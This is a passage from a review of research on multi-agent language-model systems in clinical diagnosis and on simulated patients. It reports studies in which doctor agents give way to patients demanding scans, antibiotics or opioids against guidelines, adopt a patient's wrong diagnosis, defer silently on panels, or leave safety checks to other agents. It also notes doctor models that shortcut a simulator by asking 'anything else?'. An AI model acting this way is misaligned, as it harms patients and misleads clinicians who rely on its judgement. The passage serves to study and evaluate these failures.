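The other agents still had some effect. Removing the checking agent from the full team raised the error from 5.02 to 5.24. Invented or unsupported evidence appeared in 29.7% of cases with the direct answer, 21.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 7.6% with the team. This is a much clearer reduction than Jang and colleagues found, perhaps because the team included an agent that only compared the reasoning with the transcript.

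None of these versions is accurate enough to rely on for an individual patient. The PHQ-8's severity bands are about five points wide, so an average error of five points can easily misclassify someone with mild depression as moderate. The researchers had deleted the interviewer's questions from the transcripts, which must have made short answers such as "yes" hard to interpret for both the team and the single model.

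### Many separate jobs

Dividing work among agents has a much larger effect when the tasks are unrelated. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave AI systems batches of 5 to 80 tasks, such as finding a research abstract, extracting facts from a discharge note or calculating a dose. They compared a single agent that received the whole batch at once with an orchestrator that sent each task to a separate worker agent with one tool.

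Averaged across four models, accuracy with five tasks was 90.6% for the workers and 73.1% for the single agent. With 80 tasks, it fell to 65.3% for the workers and 16.6% for the single agent. The strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed above 91% when the tasks were divided among workers but fell to 33.9% when one agent did them all. Some weaker models failed to return a readable answer for the larger batches.

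The workers never talked to one another, so discussion cannot explain their success. Their advantage was that each had a short context with nothing irrelevant in it. A single model would have had the same advantage if it had handled the 80 tasks one at a time, with a fresh context for each. The experiment is a good argument against putting 80 patients' requests into one prompt, but it has little bearing on whether five specialists should discuss one patient.

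Zhu and colleagues found another advantage for teams in longer technical work, where the system had to analyse hospital data and produce a working result. On one set of modelling tasks, the OpenManus team produced a correct solution 41.67% of the time, compared with 8.33% for the single model. These percentages would fit five and one correct solutions out of 12 tasks. The single model also produced no result in half of the tasks. But the team could run its code and correct the errors, while the single model only had to write the code, so the tools may account for most of the difference. On simpler data extraction from another hospital's records, the single model tied with the best team at 83.33%.

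### Delay, cost and lost information

Most medical agent teams use far more computation than one model, and patients or staff wait longer for the answer. On the AgentClinic cases, the most accurate version of OpenManus used about 169,000 tokens and took 69 seconds per patient, while Llama-4 alone used about 15,000 tokens and took 32 seconds. *ConfAgents* (2025) describes a setting where a team took nearly 50 times as long as one model on exam questions, often for a marginal gain. Spieser and colleagues put the usual increase in tokens at 15 to 50 times.

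How much the delay matters depends on the use. Ten minutes is acceptable for a second opinion on a rare disease, but a patient answering questions on a phone may give up if each reply takes one minute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Aegle's extra steps could be a problem in a live clinic.

Dividing work among agents can also save money. In tests by Klang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini took about three times as long on five tasks with an orchestrator as without one. At 80 tasks, the orchestrated version was almost three times as fast as the single agent and used about one sixty-fifth of the tokens, because the single agent kept reprocessing a growing record of everything it had done.

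Information can get lost when one agent summarises a case for the next, and this may have happened in the depression study. Without the retrieval and checking agents, one agent summarised the symptoms and another estimated the severity. Their error was 5.33 points, compared with 5.18 for a single model that read the transcript and reasoned step by step. The difference is small and the test had only 37 interviews, but the result is consistent with the summary sometimes omitting useful information.

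A simple precaution is to give the final agent the original material as well as the summaries. All the teams that Jang and colleagues tested worked this way. The extra material makes the last step longer and more expensive, and the final agent can still repeat another agent's error. Experiments that plant such errors can measure how often this happens.

### Which tasks favour division

The case for using several agents is strongest when the work consists of separate parts that each need only a little of the available information, such as extracting dates from 80 discharge notes. Dividing the work also makes sense when a second agent adds something the first did not have. It may have a tool or reference library that one part of the work needs, or it may be able to check a draft against something definite, such as a transcript or the result of running the code.

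Results for diagnosis are more mixed. Extra agents are most likely to help early on, when the patient has not yet mentioned important facts and asking one more question takes little effort. They may also help with rare diseases, where a longer list of candidates is useful and there is time to work through it. In those cases, the system should keep a useful suggestion from one specialist even if the others do not repeat it. If all the facts are given at the start, as in an exam question, one strong model that reasons step by step is usually the better choice.

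Some work is harder to divide among agents than it looks. If a patient takes eight medicines, eight agents could each check the dose of one drug. But any of the 28 pairs of drugs could be a dangerous combination, and an agent that sees only one drug cannot detect this, so at least one agent has to read the whole list.

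## Experiments that disturb one agent to see what the others do

Researchers can test how a team of agents handles an error by introducing one deliberately. They run a case normally, run it again with one agent's behaviour or information changed, and compare the final decisions. In the chest-pain consultation, they might have the patient agent insist that he has pulled a muscle. If the doctor agent diagnoses the heart attack in 80% of normal runs and 60% of altered ones, the patient's insistence has lowered the rate of correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points, since everything else stayed the same.

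A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the test needs many cases or repeated runs. An extra message can alter the answer just by prompting the model to reconsider, so a comparison version with a harmless extra message also helps. Researchers can also remove information instead of adding it. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a stress test that removed the complaint and history from the patient agent's instructions, so the agent had to make up its own symptoms.

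### A misleading hint to the doctor agent

In the system Liu and colleagues tested, the doctor agent has ten turns with the patient agent and up to five with a specialist agent. A priming agent inserts a hint, such as a suggestion to consider dermatology, particularly skin cysts. The hint may be right or wrong, and may come with two or three sentences of reasons. Liu and colleagues call these hints "human interventions", but a language model wrote them and no doctor took part.

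The doctor agent named its best diagnosis after every turn. Liu and colleagues placed the hint at a turn where that diagnosis had changed sharply in an undisturbed run, because they expected the agent to be least settled there. Across 50 cases, the agent was right 50% of the time without a hint, 56% with a correct hint and 60% with a correct hint and reasons. Wrong hints, with or without reasons, lowered accuracy to 48%, a net loss of one case.

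The effect was much larger in 25 cases that had such a turn in both the patient interview and the specialist consultation. Without a hint, the doctor agent diagnosed 60% of these correctly. The table shows its accuracy (%) with hints at different points.

| Hint | During the patient interview | During the specialist consultation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 | 76 |
| Correct, with reasons | 64 | 52 | 60 |
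| Wrong | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, with reasons | 32 | 48 | 36 |

The wrong hints in the patient interview are the best test of whether the specialist agent corrects the doctor agent, because the consultation followed the interview. Correct diagnoses still fell from 15 to 8, so the specialist agent evidently did not correct most of the resulting errors. However, the doctor agent could skip the consultation, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often the specialist agent corrected or repeated the error, only that wrong hints led to more disagreements between the two agents.

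The published transcripts suggest that a hint does harm only if it is plausible. The doctor agent ignored all three hints about diabetes when the patient had rectal bleeding and a lump. When the patient was a baby with a swollen belly, the agent followed a hint about tumours, asked about lumps and bruising, and missed Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder present from birth.

In a larger run of 1,061 scenarios, wrong hints did not lower accuracy. The hint always came just before the specialist consultation, and accuracy was 25.4% with no hint, 26.9% with a wrong hint and 29.7% with a wrong hint and reasons for it. Any hint may make the doctor agent reconsider, or the specialist agent may have corrected the wrong ones. Either way, the fall from 60% to 32% was measured on 25 unstable cases and is a poor guide to the system as a whole.

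### Patients with the wrong idea about their illness

Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 23 biases into the instructions of AgentClinic's patient or doctor agent. One patient agent, for example, distrusted the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 52% to 48% at worst, a drop that could be due to chance. Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor agent had cognitive biases, such as fixating on a recent diagnosis.

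GPT-4 may have looked robust partly because it openly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues about gender bias, so those runs barely tested the other agents. Schmidgall and colleagues also asked the biased patient agents how much they trusted the doctor. Those ratings are hard to interpret, because an agent told to distrust its doctor will probably give a low rating however good the care is.

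A patient who argues for one wrong diagnosis can do more damage. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, ran 1,273 MedQA cases with two versions of a patient agent. One gave a balanced account, while the other believed a tempting wrong answer from the MedQA question, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. After three exchanges, the doctor model chose among the question's four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

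| Doctor model | Balanced patient | Patient with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 |

GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. For every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief, which Zuo and colleagues take as a sign of conformity. But each question has three wrong options, so a third of random errors would match too. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of conformity, although it combines the effects of the patients' stated belief and their slanted account.

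In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the conversation from the effect of new evidence. Their patient agent gives all the facts at the start, then presses its belief for three turns without adding any symptoms, so any change of diagnosis comes from the conversation. They tested nine models on 1,391 cases and ran each conversation five times.

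On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. When the patient's diagnosis was a disease the researchers had invented, Gemma 3 27B accepted it in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

When the patient expressed mild doubt without naming any disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Most models changed it least often when the patient only asked a follow-up question. The models seem to treat an objection as evidence in itself.

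Overall, the changes in diagnosis did more harm than good. When the patient's belief was close to the truth, accuracy on the MedQA cases fell by 11.3 to 31.9 points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' optional reasoning modes, so the losses might be different with reasoning on.

### Patients who demand unnecessary treatment

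A doctor agent can get the diagnosis right and still agree to the wrong treatment. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three emergency patients who each want something that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, antibiotics for sinusitis that is probably viral, and opioids for a strained back. The doctor agent's prompt includes the relevant guideline and an instruction to be empathetic. The patient agent keeps pressing for ten exchanges, whatever the doctor agent says.

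Three assessor agents, running on models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, then read the transcript. The doctor agent counts as having given way if at least two of them say it agreed to the request.

Peng and colleagues ran 75 encounters with each of 19 models in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave way, while Mistral Medium 3.1 gave way every time. Newer models were not consistently firmer, and a model's average could hide a weakness on one type of request. GPT-5 gave way in 17.3% of its encounters overall, but in 52% of those involving a request for a CT scan and none of the others. Across all models, the rate was 44.0% for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models react more strongly to vivid dangers, such as addiction, than to diffuse ones, such as radiation.

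The patient's tactics hardly mattered:

| Tactic | Doctor agent gave way (%) |
|---|---|
| Cites studies | 39.3 |
| Expresses fear of a serious illness | 36.1 |
| Describes friends or other doctors who agreed | 35.8 |
| Keeps demanding and challenges the doctor's judgement | 35.4 |
| Treats the request as already settled | 35.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, possibly because every patient agent was equally stubborn. The study had no patient who asked once and accepted the answer, so it cannot show how often the doctor agents would have agreed to a polite first request.

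Two physicians rated 95 of the transcripts and agreed almost perfectly with the assessor agents on whether the doctor agent had given way. One physician also judged that it had avoided the question in 5.3% of the transcripts, and the other in 10.5%. The assessor agents' vote never produced that verdict. The Google model had classified some of these cases as avoidance, but the other two models outvoted it.

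### How a panel settles on a wrong answer

Specialist agents on a panel can lose a correct minority view in the same way. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) describes a test in which scripted colleagues gave a clinical agent their answers without reasons. One colleague's wrong answer had no effect in 20 cases, but when two colleagues gave the same wrong answer, the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases. Agents followed a wrong answer in 42% of 100 cases when it was stated confidently and in 14% when it was hedged.

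*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, reports that models were more likely to give up a right answer when other agents agreed on a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer when the others agreed on the right one. Labelling another agent as an authority made models more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

Panels also agree with very little discussion. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "silent agreement" for cases where agents settle on an answer without meaningful critique or checking. On hard exam questions, this happened 61% of the time with MDAgents and 64% with MedAgents. On questions about research abstracts, the figures were 61% and 89%.

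Wang and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that silent agreement is a dominant cause of failure. Silent agreement occurred in 61.9% of MedAgents' errors on the exam questions and in 64% of all its answers, so answers reached this way were no more likely to be wrong than the others. MDAgents shows a modest link between silent agreement and error, with silent agreement in 68.1% of errors and 61% of all answers.

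*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* examines panels in which nobody planted an error. An auditor agent monitored six panel systems across 14,400 cases without intervening. In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated an earlier view instead of going back to the evidence. In 5.11%, the panel dropped a correct minority view. In one brain scan, for example, the radiologist agent saw that the fluid-filled spaces were enlarged, but two other agents judged them normal and outvoted it.

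Agents deferred to a role more often, in 28.76% of cases, which makes little sense when one model plays every role. With one pelvic scan, the final agent followed the "radiologist" to a wrong answer although two other specialists had kept the right one. The auditor also found that agents produced no real specialist reasoning in 42.73% of cases.

Deference affected 35.30% of first-round summaries and 68.75% of third-round ones. The cases that reach a third round are probably the disputed ones, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that longer discussion causes deference. The rates are also approximate, because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 auditor alarms they checked.

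### Checks that each agent leaves to another

An agent can also notice a problem and leave it for somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in software and consulting work. None of the tasks was a clinical consultation, although one was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

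Srinivasan and colleagues asked either a single agent or a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents to write a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. All the agents ran on the same Claude model. The program could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with two other models. On a news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so results from one task do not predict a model's behaviour on another.

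In the sepsis task, agents in teams ran the finished program less often, found the cases it missed less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they found such cases. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

A clinical team could plausibly fail in the same way. In the chest-pain consultation, the doctor agent and the cardiology agent might each assume that the other had checked the patient's tablets before the cardiology agent recommended a blood thinner. The experiment gives a reason to look for this failure, but no estimate of how often it happens.

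### Do the remedies work?

Some researchers hoped that conversation between agents would itself reduce bias. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) explored this idea with 16 case reports in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*. Later work has tested more specific changes.

**An appointed challenger** is an agent whose job is to disagree, like Dr. Challenger in MAI-DxO. Wang and colleagues added one to a GPT-4o panel answering hard MedQA questions, and accuracy rose from 36% to 50%. Among the questions that went to group discussion, only about 35 in each version, silent agreement fell from 61.8% to 17.1%. The panel reached 45% accuracy when the same challenger used a neutral tone. GPT-4o scored 48% with AFlow, which has no challenger, so the challenger clearly improved a weak panel but had little advantage over the best alternative.

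A challenger might also talk a panel out of a correct answer, since Manoranjan and colleagues found that an objection alone is often enough to change a diagnosis. Tests should count the right answers that challengers overturn as well as the wrong ones they fix. A simpler option is to tell every agent that it may disagree. In *Agents Catching Agents*, this cut the adoption of wrong answers fivefold.

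**Different underlying models** should help if copies of one model make the same mistakes, as the voting calculation suggests. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three doctor agents running the same model with a panel that combined o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On rare diseases, the mixed panel's first-choice diagnosis was right 39.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% to 36.6% for the single-model panels. Gemini alone scored 37.6%, higher than the panel of three Gemini agents.

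The mixed panel's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the best panel of identical models. Its advantage was smaller for the first choice, which was right in only one more of 165 difficult case reports than the o4-mini panel's. The mixed panel also sometimes lost a correct diagnosis that the best single model had found. Yuan and colleagues did not plant errors, so it is still unclear whether a mixed panel is harder to mislead.

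**Using a separate model for the final diagnosis** recovered much of the accuracy that doctor models lost with Zuo and colleagues' biased patients. Instructions warning the doctor model about bias had helped only slightly and inconsistently. When o1-mini, a reasoning model, read the transcript and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most models. The doctor model had also given its final answer from the full transcript in the original test, so the improvement probably comes from using a better model for the last step rather than from dividing the work.

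In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues named one programmer agent the safety lead, giving it responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models, by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

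A clinical version would need one agent with the authority to reopen any decision, for example by ordering the repeat troponin test itself. That agent would also need limits, because the safety score in the sepsis task rewarded catching more cases, while treatment cost $4,000 per patient. In a hospital, an agent that aimed only to avoid missing disease could admit far too many people.

### How often such errors arise in practice

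The experiments with planted errors cannot show how common those errors are in practice, because the researchers decided how often to plant them. For example, suppose a doctor agent orders an unnecessary scan for 44% of headache patients who press for one, the average in SycoEval-EM. If one headache patient in 100 presses that hard, about 4 in every 1,000 get an unnecessary scan for this reason. If one in five does, the number rises to 88. Only records of real consultations can show how many patients press that hard.

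Planted errors may also be harder or easier to resist than natural ones. Real patients may give up after one explanation, whereas Peng and colleagues' patient agents never did. But a scripted hint about diabetes in a patient with rectal bleeding is easy to reject because it doesn't fit, while a model's own mistakes usually look reasonable to it and to any copies of it on the panel.

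## Patient agents compared with real people

Most of the results so far depend on a patient agent. A patient agent that behaves unlike a real patient can make a doctor agent look better or worse than it is. Researchers have compared patient agents with case records, with transcripts of people acting as patients and, in one large study, with members of the public. The agents usually get the facts of a case right but are much less reliable at imitating how people behave.

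### Building a patient agent

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly complete method, used for 5,200 invented cases. It starts with a **case record**. For each disease, the researchers list the core symptoms, warning signs, risk factors and similar diseases, using guidelines, textbooks and medical encyclopedias. Several agents turn this list into a patient, starting with an outline, then adding an age, habits and medical history, and finally details such as how long each symptom has lasted and which symptoms are absent. Another agent writes the opening complaint. Automatic checks catch problems such as a missing core symptom or a contradictory timeline.

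The program then splits the record into a list of single facts, such as "duration: two weeks" or "trigger: bright light". For the man with chest pain, the list would include the pressure in his chest, the pain in his left arm and the tablet for high blood pressure. Short, separate facts are easier to reveal one at a time and to compare with what the agent says.

Some patient agents also follow **rules on what to volunteer**. *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) divides symptoms into primary and secondary ones, and its agent holds back the secondary ones for several turns. *Med-PMC* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to classify each of the doctor's messages before the patient replies. Some doctor models took a shortcut by repeatedly asking whether there was any other information, so the patient agent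 now responds by requesting a more specific question. This makes the test fairer but the patient less realistic, since real doctors often ask "anything else?" and real patients answer.

The rules also have to cover questions that the record doesn't answer. The MedDialogRubrics agent gives a plausible answer that fits the record, the Med-PMC agent says "I don't know", and the one in *Doctorina MedBench* gives an uncertain or negative reply. But an invented answer can create a false lead, a "no" may be untrue, and "I don't know" is hard to believe when the question is about something a patient would know, such as whether his back hurts.

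The designers then give the patient agent a **personality**. Elhilali and colleagues' system has 12 traits, an anxiety score from 1 to 5 and a setting for health literacy (how well the patient understands medical information). An anxious patient keeps asking for reassurance, while a stoic one plays down the symptoms. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain care instructions to patients leaving hospital, also varies how well the patient remembers past illnesses. Med-PMC chooses the facts in a reply first, then rewrites the reply to fit the personality.

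A patient agent's facts and personality seem to need separate controls. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulator of psychiatric consultations, tested its patient agent with different parts removed. The part that selects memories mainly controlled what the patient disclosed and how much it invented. The part that sets how symptoms appear in a particular patient mainly controlled realism. Without it, the patient could be factually correct but clinically unrealistic.

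The last step is to check each reply. In MedDialogRubrics, if a reply conflicts with the list of facts, the program suppresses it and adds a warning to the agent's context, for example that the record describes a non-smoker. The agent then corrects its answer, and the warning stays in the context so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

Gong and colleagues measured how often the agent made up or contradicted facts. The rate was 12.9% with basic instructions, 7.6% when the agent had to keep to the list of facts, and 4.9% when the correction step was added. They call the result "hallucination-free" despite the remaining errors. If the 4.9% rate applies to each reply and errors are independent, a 12-turn consultation has a 45% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.951¹²). The correction step checks for conflicts with the record, so it could easily miss invented details that don't contradict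 it.

### Five agents playing one patient

In *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients*, published in June 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues divided these jobs among five agents to create a patient for medical students to interview.

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Character mapping | Expands the teacher's settings, such as age and personality, into a detailed profile with hidden aims and defensive habits |
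| Memory management | Splits the case report into small units and finds the ones relevant to each question |
| Information processing | Judges the type and quality of the student's question and selects instructions for the reply |
| Language generation | Writes the reply |
| Rethinking | Checks that the reply doesn't echo the question, show too much medical knowledge or give away too much, and has it changed if it does |

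The researchers compared this team with a single model, using Qwen3-32B for both. Five physicians from a dental hospital in Beijing rated replies in dental cases without knowing which system produced them. To count turns, the researchers used full consultations held by a doctor agent.

| Measure | One model | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically accurate replies | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Misleading replies | 4.7% | 1.3% |
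| Role-playing (out of 40) | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| Suitability for teaching (out of 5) | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| Turns per consultation | 7.5 | 13 |

The single model was slightly more accurate than the team, but the difference could be due to chance. The team's clearest advantage was that it gave fewer misleading replies, which are medically inaccurate statements based on something outside the case report. Its lead in role-playing was statistically significant but less than one point out of 40, and both scores were close to the maximum. The difference in turns may matter more to a teacher, because the single model released much of its information early and a student would have had less to find out.

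The team took about three seconds to reply, slightly longer than the single model. Qu and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode for both systems because it pushed the average delay above 18 seconds, too long for a conversation. Their results therefore don't show whether a single model with reasoning switched on would match the team.

The comparison is also flawed, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, because the character mapping agent gave the team a much richer personality profile than the single model received. Some or all of the improvement may come from that profile. Giving the single model the finished profile would be a simple test of this.

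The questions in the main test were also well phrased, unlike those of many beginners. In a smaller test with bad questions, the team reacted more appropriately than the single model to questions full of jargon or recited from a template, but it tended to overreact to leading questions.

### The ways a patient agent can be wrong

Patient agents make several kinds of fidelity error. The chest-pain case provides an example of each.

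| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction: the reply conflicts with the record | He says he has never smoked |
| Invention: the reply adds a fact that is not in the record | He mentions a fever last week |
| Revealing the diagnosis | He says he is having an NSTEMI |
| Volunteering too much | His first reply covers the arm pain, the sweating, the smoking and his father's heart attack |
| Textbook wording | He reports "substernal pressure radiating to the left arm" |
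| Excessive cooperation | He answers every question fully and accepts at once that it is only indigestion |
| Too little variety | He would describe the same illness in the same way at 85, in a second language, with little schooling or in a panic |

A reviewer with the case record can spot contradictions, invented details and leaked diagnoses in a simulated patient's answers. The questionnaire in *VeriSim* (2026), a system for testing medical AI with simulated patients who communicate badly, has yes-or-no questions for these errors and a separate five-point scale for realism. Judging whether a simulated patient is too cooperative, or too similar to other simulated patients, requires a comparison with real people.

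### Errors of fact

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) built patient agents from transcripts of consultations about breathing problems. In these consultations, senior medical students played the doctor and resident doctors played the patient. GPT-4o received a summary of each patient and answered the same questions as the resident.

Two reviewers checked 1,094 of GPT-4o's turns. They found false, fabricated or misleading information in 2.8%, missing information in 0.31% and unnecessary repetition in 0.26%. These rates are low, but the consultations averaged 52 turns, so 2.8% means about one and a half false statements per patient. A false statement may be harmless, but one about smoking, for example, could change the diagnosis.

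How much a patient agent leaks depends heavily on what it knows, as the MIRA and ClinVerse tests showed.

### Length, wording and hesitation

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten models with human actors from the same collection of transcripts. Each model answered the same 1,095 questions and remarks from the doctor.

The human actors used an average of 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o (11.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B used 89.7, almost seven times as many as the actors. Newer models were not necessarily closer, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3. The actors also used an average of 1.12 interjections per turn, including fillers such as "um". Every model used fewer, from 0.48 to 0.96, even though most of them spoke at greater length.

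The models also seemed to keep too closely to the question. On one measure of similarity in meaning between a question and its answer, the human actors scored 0.60 and the models scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The models also expressed more negative emotion. A text classifier rated 69.3% of the actors' replies as neutral. The models' share was 18.3 percentage points lower, and the classifier found more fear, disgust and sadness in their replies.

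No researcher checked these automatic measures against clinicians' judgement, and the "disgust" may partly reflect descriptions of phlegm. Doctors acting as patients may also speak more neatly than real patients. If so, the models are further from real patients than these figures suggest.

In the earlier GPT-4o study, 50 psychology undergraduates tried to tell the agents from the actors. Without help, they judged 68% of the agents' dialogues and 78% of the actors' dialogues to be human, so they mostly guessed "human" whatever they read. A hint that computers avoid words such as "um" raised the share of agents they recognised from 32% to 52%. GPT-4o can therefore pass as human with untrained readers, but an experienced clinician might notice more.

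Designers can correct some of these habits. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) modified PatientSim, a widely used simulator that varies a patient's language proficiency, personality, memory and confusion. PatientSim's patients often give enough detail for a diagnosis, while real patients often describe their symptoms too vaguely for one. The researchers therefore made current symptoms less specific, let fluent patients offer their own diagnosis instead of describing their symptoms, and had talkative patients hide missing information behind irrelevant detail. Clinicians found the revised patients more realistic.

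### Patients who agree too easily

Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, tested behaviour in harder conversations. They took four children's health scenarios from practice OSCEs at the University of Leeds and had GPT-3.5 play both the patient or parent and the doctor. Three paediatric consultants and three experienced patient volunteers read the results.

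The readers agreed in 21 of 24 ratings that the patient agent expressed emotion well, in 16 that it seemed authentic and in 15 that it was faithful to its role. The volunteers were more favourable than the consultants, calling it authentic in 10 of 12 ratings, compared with 6 of 12 for the consultants.

The agent's worst failing was that it disclosed too much at once. In one scenario, a teenage girl has harmed herself after an argument with her boyfriend. When the doctor asked what had happened, the agent described the argument, the injury and the girl's regret in a single reply. A real teenager might need most of the appointment to say that much, and waiting for it is one of the skills the station teaches. The consultants also noted that the agent changed its opinions more easily than real patients do.

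The agent sometimes repeated the doctor's statements almost word for word. Saggar and colleagues think this would be less pronounced with a human doctor, because two language models tend to reinforce each other's habits. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. Instructions can also make a patient agent more stubborn, as in the tests with patients who press for treatment.

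Evaluators have made similar complaints about other models. Four physicians who interviewed Elhilali and colleagues' simulated patients found their symptoms coherent and their timelines believable, but their uncertainty, memory lapses and conversational flow less convincing. Most of the physicians' ratings were still 4 or 5 out of 5. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) describes an "empathy gap" that recurs in evaluations of AI standardised patients, which speak fluently but feel different to the students talking to them.

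### Patients who are too alike

Simulated patients can be poor substitutes for real people when a test needs hundreds of different patients, even if each one is convincing alone. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little diversity as the most common problems with simulated patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) measured the lack of diversity in 17 models, mostly with mental health questionnaires.

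One of these is the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression and scores each answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two people can reach the same total with very different answers. One person with a total of 18 might answer 2 to all nine questions, while another might answer 3 to six and 0 to the rest because she sleeps badly and feels worthless but eats normally. The researchers therefore compared models with real respondents who had the same total.

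At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while simulated patients did so for 0–4.5%. The simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, as if each were the average of all patients. Across the questionnaires, two real people with the same total differed from each other 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated patients did.

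The paper explains this with what it calls an "information budget". Differences between simulated patients can come only from their descriptions or from randomness in the model's answers. A description that only names one of four severity levels contains at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to tell four patients apart. Randomness adds little, because a model given the same description nearly always answers a question the same way. More detailed descriptions, larger models and reasoning all helped, but none removed the problem.

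People who fake an illness answer more like real patients than models do. In one study of trauma symptoms, researchers told 39 uninjured students to fake an injury to get money off their tuition. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. The 17 models, playing an injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often. The groups of students were small, but the gap is too wide to be explained by group size.

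This lack of variation can make tests of other agents misleading. If every simulated patient has every symptom, an agent that assesses depression is never tested on recognising that a symptom is absent, and one that always answers "present" would score very well. The models also overstate severity. When instructed to simulate mild depression, they produced a median PHQ-9 total of 12, above the mild range of 5 to 9. In simulated interviews, an assessment agent placed only a quarter of the patients in the severity range specified in their instructions.

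The most effective remedy was to give the model a real person's pattern of symptoms and let it choose only the wording. This restored half to two thirds of the missing variety in interviews, and the assessment agent then placed about half of the patients in the right range.

Depression questionnaires measure only one way that patients vary. There is less evidence on age, language and education, and most of it describes settings that designers have added rather than comparisons with real people from those groups. Med-PMC, for example, combines two genders and five occupations to make ten personas. Qu and colleagues, who tested only in Chinese, found that their simulated patients matched the case reports least well in paediatrics, probably because a small child can't describe an illness in detail. They suggest simulating a parent instead.

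### The Oxford study of 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, most directly test whether simulated people can predict what real people do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

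The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would at home, usually a search engine or health website. Each person read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. Later they repeated the experiment with simulated users in place of the participants. They had GPT-4o play every user and instructed it to rely on the scenario, speak in lay terms and consult the other model before answering.

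| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right level of care (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People with a model | Under 34.5 | Under 44.2 |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

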